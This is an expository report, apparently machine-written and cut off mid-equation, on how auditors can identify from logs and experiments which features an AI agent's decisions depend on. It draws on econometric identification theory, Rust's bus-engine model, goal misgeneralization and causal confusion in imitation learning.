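# Identifying the state variables an AI agent conditions on from its behaviour

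## What does it mean for an agent to condition on a variable?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about a situation, chooses an action, observes what happens and chooses again. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the situation as text and writes the next action as text, such as a database query or a reply to a customer. People who deploy such an agent, or are affected by its decisions, often want to know which features of a situation influence its choices. A bank, for example, may need to know whether an applicant's postcode affects its loan assistant's choices. In this report, an auditor is anyone who tries to answer such a question using only what the agent saw and did, without access to its internals.

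Economists have faced a version of this problem for decades when studying people and firms. In structural econometrics, they fit explicit models of decision-making to recorded choices, and they have proved theorems about when those records can reveal a factor they never observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and its counterpart in machine learning.

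Suppose a company runs an agent that either escalates each customer-support ticket to a human or closes it. An auditor sorts a year of records by the amount of money in dispute and finds that the agent escalated 80% of the high-amount tickets and 20% of the low-amount ones. The agent may condition on the amount, but these percentages do not establish that it does.

### Histories and policies

The agent's history is everything it has seen and done before it chooses an action. For the support agent, that means the company's instructions, the text of the ticket, the customer's record and the results of any look-ups it has made. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a for each history h, written π(a | h). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents built on language models in these terms, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*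 (2025) defines an agent as nothing more than such a function. Economists normally use "policy" for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust point out, but here it always means the decision rule. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions from one run of the agent.

A state variable is a feature of the situation or the history that the action probabilities may depend on, such as the amount, the customer's age or the number of earlier complaints. The auditor describes situations using a list of these features, called the feature vocabulary. In the support case, the list contains only the amount. Econometricians call probabilities like the 80% and 20% conditional choice probabilities, meaning the probability of an action given the state variables the auditor records. Each is an average over all the tickets that share one description.

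A hidden variable is a state variable that affects the agent's choices but is missing from the auditor's data. The agent may be able to read it on every ticket. Suppose the agent escalates every ticket from a business account and closes every other ticket, whatever the amount. If 80% of high-amount tickets and 20% of low-amount tickets come from business accounts, the auditor will see escalation rates of 80% and 20%. The rule is deterministic, but it looks random to someone who cannot see the account type. Economists rely heavily on this fact. In the models Rawat and Rust survey, the decision maker follows a deterministic rule, and the choices look probabilistic because the observer sees only part of what the decision maker sees. If the agent is a language model, its choices may actually be random, because language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution. The agent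 might be escalating each high-amount ticket with probability 0.8.

### Identification and observational equivalence

More tickets would not help the auditor choose between those two accounts. With a million records, the percentages would settle at 80.0 and 20.0, and both accounts would still fit. This is a failure of identification. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes estimation as "how" to learn from data and identification as "what" the data can teach. It traces the term "identification" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated problems caused by finite samples from the limits that remain with infinitely many observations.

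*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives a definition of identification that applies directly here. Let φ stand for everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and θ for what one wants to know. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if the same φ could arise under either. θ is identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. For the support auditor, φ consists of the two escalation rates and the share of high-amount tickets, and θ is whether the policy depends on the amount. It does under the random rule based on the amount but not under the account-type rule. Both rules imply the same φ, so θ is not identified.

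Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), by contrast, studied an estimation problem in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules over ten named fields, then asked a stronger model to work out each rule from ten examples of inputs and decisions. When the small models had not been trained to explain themselves, the stronger model predicted 94% of further decisions correctly for rules that used one field and 57% for rules that used four, where guessing gets about half. The record included all ten fields, but ten examples were too few, and accuracy rose when the stronger model got more.

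The support auditor can get around this either by collecting another kind of data, such as records that include the account type, or by making an assumption, such as that no unrecorded feature varies with the amount. Lewbel insists that identification, even in experiments, always rests on a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the behaviour and how the data arose.

### A definition, and what it leaves open

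Let z and w be features of histories. The policy depends on z, given w, if there are two histories that agree on w, differ in z and give different action probabilities. In symbols, there exist h and h′ such that

w(h) = w(h′), z(h) ≠ z(h′), and π(· | h) ≠ π(· | h′).

Saying that an agent conditions on z means this, for some stated w. The table below applies the definition to four support tickets under two possible policies. For simplicity, the tickets are equally common. Ages are as of 31 December 2026.

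| History | Amount | Customer's age | Birth year | Probability of escalating, amount-only policy | Probability of escalating, amount-and-age policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | high | 30 | 1996 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| h2 | high | 70 | 1956 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| h3 | low | 30 | 1996 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| h4 | low | 70 | 1956 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Let z be age and w be the amount. The pair h1 and h2 have the same amount but different ages, as do h3 and h4. Under the amount-only policy, the probabilities are equal within each pair, so the policy does not depend on age, given the amount. Under the amount-and-age policy, h1 and h2 have probabilities 0.6 and 1.0, so the policy does depend on age, given the amount. One such difference is enough, even though h3 and h4 have the same probability. An auditor who records only the amount will find 80% and 20% under either policy.

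Whether a policy counts as depending on z can change with the choice of w. If w is empty, even the amount-only policy counts as depending on age, because h1 and h4 differ in age and have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, even though the amount causes that difference. To isolate z, w must include everything else in the history that could matter. But w can also include too much. If it includes the birth year, no two of these tickets have the same w and different ages, so no policy counts as depending on age given birth year.

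That last case illustrates a general limit. We can group histories together whenever the policy gives them the same action probabilities. The amount-only policy makes two groups, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, while the amount-and-age policy makes three, {h1}, {h2} and {h3, h4}. An auditor who could observe the agent's choice on every history, as many times as they liked, would learn these groups and their action probabilities, but nothing more. To see why, suppose the policy has the form π(a | h) = g(a, f(h)), where f(h) is some description of the history, such as its amount and age. Let r be any one-to-one recoding of that description, such as replacing age by 2026 minus age. Define a new rule g′(a, y) = g(a, r⁻¹(y)), which undoes the recoding and then applies g. Using g′ with r(f(h)) gives the same probability for every action on every history. So on these tickets, the auditor cannot determine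 from the agent's choices whether it uses age or birth year.

Two variables that group one set of histories in the same way may group a larger set differently. If the records went back to 2016, they would include customers who were 30 then, born in 1986, and customers who are 30 now, born in 1996. Age and birth year would then group the tickets differently, and an auditor could find out which grouping the policy follows. Anyone who claims that an agent conditions on z should therefore specify the set of histories the claim covers.

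Automata theory has a classic version of this grouping, in which the smallest machine that accepts a given set of strings is unique except for the names of its states. For random processes, *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* puts two histories in one class, called a causal state, if and only if they give the same distribution over futures. It reports that this is the unique simplest grouping that predicts as well as possible. Despite the name, the construction concerns prediction rather than causation. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends it to systems that receive inputs and produce outputs, as agents do, and *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses the extended version to model agents.

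These classes are finer than the groups in the table because they depend on all of the agent's future actions, for every way the conversation might continue, while the groups depend only on its next action. For example, two tickets may each have a 20% chance of escalation now, but one mentions a lawyer, which will make the agent escalate as soon as the customer writes again. These tickets would fall in the same group but in different classes.

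### Predicting, changing and representing

People who say that an agent "uses" the amount may mean that the amount predicts the action, that changing the amount would change the action, or that the agent represents the amount internally. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to establish, because the records are enough to show that knowing the amount helps someone guess the support agent's choice. When w is everything else in the history, the definition concerns whether changing the amount would change the action. In the records, the two escalation rates differ by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. By Lewbel's treatment of experiments, a difference like this equals the average effect of changing the amount if which tickets have high amounts is unrelated to how the agent would act on each ticket at either amount. Randomly assigning the amounts would ensure that. If the agent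 decides by account type instead, the rates still differ by 0.6, but changing the amount has no effect.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, encountered this distinction in a real model. They trained a language model to judge whether an immune-cell receptor binds a given peptide, a short protein fragment, from the sequences and the printed output of five analysis tools. The model scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A simple text classifier showed that fragments of a database identifier, left over in a file name, partly predicted the correct answer (0.64 on the same scale). As the paper notes, this did not show that the language model relied on these fragments. So the researchers deleted the identifiers from every input and reran the same frozen model, and its score fell to 0.50. When they instead deleted the peptide, which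 is half of what the question is about, the score was 0.82. Deleting text can also remove other signals or produce inputs unlike anything in training, and Liu and colleagues confine their conclusion to the relation between inputs and outputs. The evidence for that limited conclusion is strong, because deleting the peptide served as a control.

To say that a model represents a variable is to make a claim about its internals, and researchers who can inspect those internals keep finding variables that the model represents but does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make it a principle to distinguish information a system represents from information its computation uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks on nested brackets, where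 the right closing bracket depends only on the last bracket still open. They could read the depth of nesting from the networks' activations, yet on their harder tasks, removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the networks' attention to the last open bracket reduced it by 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the depth signal does feed into that attention step, so "unused" may be too strong. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which tested one language model on 28 base conversations, a conversation partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8, where it had no effect on the output, and began to affect the output only near layer 36. Zhong and colleagues found the same gap between representation and use in the tools for reading activations. With one popular method, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in the scores,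 and whether the decision rule used that field explained about another 2%.

Behaviour is also weak evidence of representation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, and the picture shows the output for every possible input, so the networks behave identically even though their internal organisation is radically different. Behaviour does support one weak inference. If an auditor changes z alone and the action probabilities change, something inside the agent must differ between the two cases, so information about z, or about some recoding of it, reaches the output. Behavioural evidence cannot show what form that information takes, and if the action probabilities do not change, z may still be represented.

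### Why behaviour, and what an AI auditor can do with it

An auditor may have only the agent's behaviour to work from. Many of the strongest models are closed, so customers can only send text to the provider's servers and receive text back. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, treat such limited access as a normal condition of auditing agents. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) audited the hotel recommendations of twelve models, eight of which were closed in this way. The agent's written reasoning may also be unavailable. *AgentTrace* (2026) assumes this and works from the agent's tool calls and their results. Deployment logs can contain even less. For example, a ticket system may keep the amount and the outcome but discard the text.

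Queries alone can still reveal a lot. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that could only send inputs and read outputs found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. The test covered only 24 flawed models, and a script written for the purpose did equally well, also without looking inside the models. These prediction models answer one question at a time, so they are easier to study than an agent with a long history.

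An auditor who can run the agent has much more freedom than an economist studying retirement, who sees each person make the decision once, in one set of circumstances, and cannot send anyone back to the age of sixty with a different pension. The auditor can rerun the agent on exactly the same input, and each fresh run is called a replicate. A hundred replicates of ticket h1 would estimate its escalation probability with a standard error of about five percentage points, enough to distinguish the amount-only policy, which escalates it with probability 0.8, from the amount-and-age policy, which does so with probability 0.6. The auditor can also reset the agent to the middle of a trajectory and let it continue from there, provided the agent keeps nothing outside the restored history, such as a memory file, and the provider has not updated the model in the meantime.

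They can also edit the input. Changing the customer's age from 30 to 70 in h1 and leaving the rest alone is an almost literal test of the definition. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) edits the stated source of a piece of evidence in this way, and describes such matched edits as its clearest way of identifying how agents respond to a source's authority. But the earlier ambiguity also arises in practice. If the ticket gives both an age and a birth year, editing only one creates a contradiction that the agent may react to, and editing both tests the two together. An auditor who has only last year's logs can't rerun, reset or edit anything, and so is in much the same position as the economist.

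## Why are logs of features and actions often not enough?

An auditor who has only last year's logs will probably fit a regression, a rule that predicts the agent's action from the recorded features, and check which features have weight in it. Even if the logs include every feature that could influence the agent, the regression can mislead, because the weights depend on which tickets happened to arrive and on what the agent did with them.

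### Features that move together

Suppose that high-amount dispute tickets nearly always come from business accounts. A log of 1,000 tickets contains 480 high-amount tickets from businesses, 500 low-amount tickets from private customers and 20 high-amount tickets from private customers. One possible policy escalates high-amount tickets with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. Another escalates business tickets with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. The two policies assign the same escalation probability to 980 of the tickets. Only the 20 high-amount tickets from private customers, 2% of the log, can be used to distinguish the policies, because the first escalates them with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

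Twenty tickets are enough for that comparison. If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09, and the two policies differ by 0.6. But twenty tickets are too few to detect smaller effects reliably. An agent that escalates high-amount tickets with probability 0.8 for businesses and 0.7 for private customers conditions on the account type, but the difference is only about one standard error. To reduce the standard error to 0.02, the auditor would need 400 such tickets, and so a log of about 20,000 tickets.

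Regression does not get around this. If the auditor regresses the action on both features, the standard error of the weight on account type is about

√(σ² / (n × V)),

where n is the number of tickets, σ² is the variance of the action around its predicted probability (0.16 here), and V is the average variance of account type among tickets with the same amount. Low-amount tickets all come from private customers, so their variance is zero. Among high-amount tickets, 96% come from businesses, which gives 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384. Half the tickets are high-amount, so V is 0.0192 and n × V is about 19. For this question, a log of 1,000 tickets is worth about 19.

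Without those 20 tickets, V is zero and no sample size helps. Every rule of the form

P(escalate) = 0.2 + b₁ × (high amount) + b₂ × (business account), with b₁ + b₂ = 0.6,

then fits the log equally well. The amount rule has b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0. But b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = −0.2 fits too, and under that rule a business account makes escalation less likely. So the auditor cannot learn even the direction of the effect. Some software will drop one of the features and some will split the weight between them, and in both cases the output reflects a convention of the software.

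### What training leaves open

The same ambiguity arises when developers train an agent. The best-known demonstration uses the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level therefore earned the same reward in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if it couldn't see the coin, so the coin may have had some influence.

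No one could have predicted this from logs of all 100,000 training levels. Moving the coin still didn't settle whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, because the wall is at the far right of each level. So the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

A little variation in training can change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The share of varied levels needed depends on the environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built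 three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute required different behaviour. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the substitute until that share reached about 10% in two of the games, while about 1% was enough in the third. When such levels are rare, a policy that fails on all of them loses little average reward, so training does little to correct it.

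These percentages concern what the agent learns. But even if an agent has learned to seek the coin, an auditor cannot tell this from logs of levels where the coin is always at the end.

An auditor also can't safely guess which of two features an agent has picked up when they occur together in the logs. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different goal, so two agents with the same most recent training can choose differently.

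The choice of model also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on two tasks, each always filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Before the swap, two of the models, π0 and SmolVLA, had similar success rates of 70% and 62%. After the swap, π0 went against its instructions and attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, trained on the same data, never attempted that task, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of trials, so ignoring the camera angle did not mean that it followed the instruction.

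Language-model agents also pick up such shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running code helps. They added an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index reference to every factual question. On the training data, a model that searched for factual questions would therefore behave identically to one that searched whenever it saw the tag. The researchers then tested their model on school maths problems with and without the tag. Its search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without. Accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the shortcut.

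The shortcut did not always form. Code-like tags on the maths problems had little effect, perhaps because the model made almost no progress on that half of its training. The researchers also weakened the link between a different tag and the factual questions. When 80% of the tagged training questions called for search, the tag still raised searches on harder maths problems by 11.7 percentage points, but at 70% it had no effect. They trained only one model per setting, so it is uncertain where the threshold lies.

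### Situations the agent rarely reaches

The contents of a log also depend on the agent's own choices. Suppose escalating a ticket ends the matter, but the customer writes again whenever the agent closes one. If the agent follows the amount rule, then out of 1,000 high-amount tickets, 200 come back for a second decision, 40 for a third and 8 for a fourth. For 1,000 low-amount tickets, the corresponding numbers are 800, 640 and 512. An auditor who wants to know whether repeated complaints make escalation more likely therefore has plenty of evidence at low amounts but little at high amounts. These gaps grow as the agent becomes more predictable. If it escalated every high-amount ticket immediately, the log would contain no high-amount ticket with a second complaint, however long the log was.

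Language-model agents can stop trying new actions early, which leaves gaps in their logs. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model play a game with ten buttons, each with an unknown average reward, for 50 presses. On average, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65%, with few new buttons tried after the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, the largest models left 55% untried. Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model, and further training on the game's rewards made it explore more. Still, a log of these games contains no cases where a neglected button gave a reward, so it cannot show how the agent would respond if one did.

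Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert from recordings, have long struggled with situations the recordings don't cover. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a copy's own actions can take it into situations the expert rarely or never visited. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a standard result about how errors then accumulate. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε per step over a run of T steps. If errors did not affect later situations, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes, so the total can grow in proportion to T²ε. With T = 20 and ε = 0.005, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 2. Similarly, a rule that an auditor fits to logs may predict 99.5% of held-out entries and still describe the agent badly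 in situations outside the log.

### Features that the agent's actions produce

Some features predict the agent's next action only because they result from its last one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The driver brakes for pedestrians, and braking switches on a dashboard light, so the program may learn to brake when the light is on.

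As an invented example, suppose a camera records ten frames per second, and once a minute a pedestrian blocks the road for three seconds. The driver brakes in those 30 frames, and the light follows one frame behind. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts 598 of every 600 frames correctly, missing only the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. But a car that followed this rule would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

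De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: a car that must climb out of a valley, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some also received the expert's previous action as input, which in the Atari games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But when the networks performed the tasks, those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other network but got a lower score in the game.

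They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a program that was given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that was not. When the two programs drove, the one given the path covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. The collision counts varied widely between runs.

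To address this, De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could use any subset of the features, tried different subsets in the task and kept the one that earned the most reward. This method found the right features for the valley car and the hopping robot within tens of trial runs.

Spencer and colleagues argue that nothing was confounded in these experiments, because the learners could see every relevant variable. Plain copying would recover the expert's rule given unlimited data covering every situation, and they attribute the failures to limited data or to models too simple to express that rule. On this account, the brake light presents an auditor with another case of correlated features, except that the driver's own behaviour maintains the correlation. Both sides agree that a cause hidden from the learner would be worse, because even unlimited data would not remove the error.

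Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", because each known case has needed its own fix or costly access to the expert. They also prove that more data cannot help in one case. They wanted a small module to correct a robot's existing controller, and trained it on the difference between a human operator's action and the controller's. Because that difference is calculated from the controller's action, giving the module that action as an input makes its task mathematically the same as learning the operator's whole action from scratch, so the module replaces the controller instead of correcting it. A support log can cause a similar problem if it includes a field, such as the destination queue, that the ticket system fills in after the agent acts. That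 field will predict escalation perfectly but reveal nothing about the agent's reasons.

An auditor of a language-model agent can't dismiss past actions as a side effect, because the agent reads them in its prompt and may condition on them. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes getting stuck in repeated sequences of actions as a well-documented failure of such agents. But repetition in a log could mean either that the last action causes the next or that whatever caused the last action is still present. To separate these explanations, Schmied and colleagues wrote the histories themselves. They filled the prompt with randomly chosen button presses and then repeated one button up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma 2 model picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the largest picked it 14% of the time. The model had not chosen any of the presses in the prompt, so its own earlier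 preferences could not explain the copying.

Agents with a lasting memory can carry this feedback from one task to the next. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) points out that an agent that has stored a misleading pattern can retrieve it on every later turn. A support agent's note about one customer could affect how it handles another customer's ticket weeks later.

### The condition that logs must meet

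All these failures occur because the logs lack the same kind of variation. To find out whether the policy depends on a feature, the auditor needs that feature to vary while all the others stay fixed, with enough histories at each value to estimate the action probabilities. Age can never vary in this way if the other features include the full date of birth and the current date.

The condition becomes hard to meet as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so 20 tickets for each would take more than 20,000 tickets, even if they were spread evenly, which real tickets never are. An auditor can use fewer by assuming, for example, that a business account changes the escalation probability equally at high and low amounts. But the 1,000-ticket log contains no low-amount business tickets, so the auditor could not use it to test that assumption.

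Someone who can influence which situations arise can create the missing variation. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies only the starting state of a simulated system. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never discards a feature that influences the expert, and that varying the starting state helps the method discard more of the features that don't. Randomising the features themselves is more direct, but an auditor who has only old logs can't use either approach.

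Such an auditor can at least check the condition before fitting anything, because it concerns only the features. In the support log, 480 of the high-amount tickets are from business accounts and 20 are from private ones, while all 500 low-amount tickets are from private accounts. The auditor can therefore draw a rough conclusion about account type when the amount is high, but none when it is low.

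## What do economists' models of sequential choice assume about the state?

When the logs lack the variation an auditor needs, the auditor can learn more only by adding assumptions. Economists who study sequences of choices rely on a standard set of assumptions. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) applies these assumptions to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine.

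Zurcher supplied records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, including monthly odometer readings and the date of each engine replacement. Rust used only one state variable from these records, the mileage since the last replacement. Replacing an engine cost about $8,000 at 1985 prices. Keeping an old one meant paying for maintenance, fuel and insurance, and risking a breakdown that would annoy passengers. Rust had no data on these running costs, so he assumed that they rise with mileage and estimated how fast from Zurcher's choices.

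### A rule that looks ahead

A new engine costs money now and saves money later, so Zurcher could not decide well by looking at one month's costs. To describe such a problem, let s be the mileage, a the action, and r(s, a) the payoff this month, which here is minus the cost. Let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that next month's mileage is s′. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next month's payoffs relative to this month's. The value V(s) is the highest expected total of discounted payoffs that anyone could achieve starting from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

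V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over every possible s′. The best action is the one with the largest bracket. Apart from ties there is only one, so an optimal rule never needs to randomise. In Rust's simplest version, the optimal rule is to replace the engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold.

The records don't fit that rule. Zurcher replaced engines at 82,400 to 387,300 miles across the fleet. The fleet included several kinds of bus, but the range was almost as wide for a single model bought in 1975, from 121,300 to 387,300 miles. Five buses of that model had passed 310,000 miles on their original engines when the records ended.

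### Reading randomness as missing state

Rust assumed that Zurcher based his decisions partly on information missing from the records, such as a mechanic's report or a strange noise from the engine. A statistician might instead add a random error to the predicted action, but Rust rejected that approach as inconsistent because it assumes that Zurcher solved the problem perfectly and then departed from the solution at random.

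The full state then has two parts, the recorded part s and an unrecorded part ε. For each action a, ε contains a payoff shock ε(a), a part of the payoff that Zurcher sees and the observer does not. Together, s and ε determine Zurcher's action. An observer who sees only s will find that Zurcher replaced some engines at a given mileage and kept others, and can record only a conditional choice probability π(a | s), the probability of action a given s. In this model, all the randomness in his choices comes from state the observer is missing, as it did for the support agent that escalated every business ticket.

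Any random behaviour can be described as a deterministic rule applied to s and ε, whether or not the agent follows such a rule. For example, an agent that escalates tickets with probability 0.8 produces the same data as a deterministic rule that escalates whenever a hidden number u, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, is below 0.8. Data therefore cannot contradict the split into s and ε on its own, and the model is testable only through its assumptions about ε.

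### The assumptions about payoff shocks

*Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) breaks the model down into separate assumptions. One of them, additive separability, means that the payoff is r(s, a) + ε(a), where s is the recorded variables, a is the action and ε(a) is the shock. The shock can therefore make an action more or less attractive, but it cannot change how much the recorded variables matter. In the paper's example of a person deciding whether to retire, unrecorded differences between people can affect their taste for leisure but not the value they place on extra consumption.

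An auditor who wrongly makes this assumption can miss a large effect. Suppose a support agent escalates high-amount tickets from businesses and low-amount tickets from private customers, and closes the rest. Switching a ticket's amount between high and low would then change every decision. Half the tickets at each amount come from businesses, but the auditor records only the amount and sees a 50% escalation rate at both. If the auditor assumes that the shocks are additive and have the same distribution at both amounts, equal rates imply that the amount makes no difference to how the agent compares escalating with closing, so the auditor would conclude that changing the amount never changes a decision.

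The conditional independence assumption restricts how the shocks behave over time. Given this month's mileage, last month's shock does not help predict this month's shock. A shock also affects the next month's mileage only through the action. If Zurcher hears a knock in an engine and keeps the engine anyway, the knock will probably still be there next month, but the assumption rules this out. It also rules out moving the knocking bus to a quieter route, where it would add fewer miles. Rust reports that the company did move its older buses to lighter work, and he left this out to keep the model simple.

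In return, the probability of a whole trajectory becomes a product of simple terms:

π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Under conditional independence, earlier decisions matter only through the recorded state they lead to. Suppose that at some range of mileage Zurcher keeps half the engines each month. He would then keep a quarter of them for two months running. If a permanent hidden fault decided every case, he would keep half of them for two months running, because he would keep the same engines each month. Rust calls conditional independence a strong assumption and devised a test of it. Later sections discuss hidden variables that persist.

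The remaining assumption is that the shocks follow an extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. The shocks are independent across actions, with mean zero and a common scale σ. A larger σ means that unrecorded factors matter more. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2023) explains that economists favour this distribution because it turns difficult integrals into short formulas. No one derived it from how people make decisions.

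### The logit formula, with an example

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards, leaving out the current shock:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here V(s) is the average value of being in state s, before the agent sees the shocks. Under the three assumptions, it has the form

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / σ),

where the sum runs over the actions. These two equations are the Bellman equation for the model with shocks. The conditional choice probability then follows the logit formula:

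π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. With two actions, the formula is easy to derive. Zurcher replaces an engine if Q(s, replace) + ε(replace) is greater than Q(s, keep) + ε(keep). That happens when ε(keep) − ε(replace) is smaller than the gap Q(s, replace) − Q(s, keep). The difference between two independent extreme-value shocks is below x with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x / σ)), so the probability of replacement is that expression with the gap in place of x.

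*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reduces the bus problem to two states, low and high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine pays 1, and the engine moves to high mileage with probability 0.5. Keeping a high-mileage engine pays 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and always leads to low mileage next month. The discount factor is 0.9. Without shocks, the optimal rule is to keep every low-mileage engine and replace every high-mileage one. Adding shocks with σ = 0.5 and solving the equations gives V(low) = 6.670, V(high) = 5.817, and the following choice probabilities.

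| Mileage | Action | Payoff now | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | keep | 1.0 | 6.619 | 0.90 |
| low | replace | −0.5 | 5.503 | 0.10 |
| high | keep | 0.2 | 5.435 | 0.47 |
| high | replace | −0.5 | 5.503 | 0.53 |

For example, replacing a high-mileage engine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 6.670 = 5.503. This is 0.068 more than keeping it, so the probability of replacement is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.068 / 0.5)), or about 0.53. Someone who cared only about the current month would compare −0.5 with 0.2 and replace the engine about 20% of the time.

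Mileage and the shocks together determine each decision in this example. Suppose that one month the shock is 0.3 for keeping a high-mileage engine and 0.1 for replacing it. The totals are 5.735 and 5.603, so the manager keeps the engine, and would do so every time those shocks occurred at that mileage. To an observer who records only "high mileage", the choice looks random, with keeping and replacing nearly equally likely.

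If the payoffs can take any value, the extreme-value assumption does not restrict the choice probabilities, because every replacement probability π strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to a gap in Q of σ log(π / (1 − π)). An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent acts differently at high and low mileage can therefore do without the assumption. It matters when someone converts probabilities into values or predicts behaviour under new conditions. In Norets and Shimizu's simulations, the standard model gave misleading predictions of that kind when the true shocks had a different distribution. They also prove that mixtures of extreme-value distributions can reproduce exactly the choice probabilities that any other shock distribution implies. Such mixtures avoid committing to one shape, but they make conclusions about payoffs less certain.

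### The same formula in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning arrived at the logit formula by another route. In inverse reinforcement learning, they observe an expert, such as a driver, and try to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. The maximum-entropy version of this method has no hidden shocks. Its agent chooses a probability q(a) for each action and gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of q,

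H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a),

which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state, the agent chooses q to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + λ H(q),

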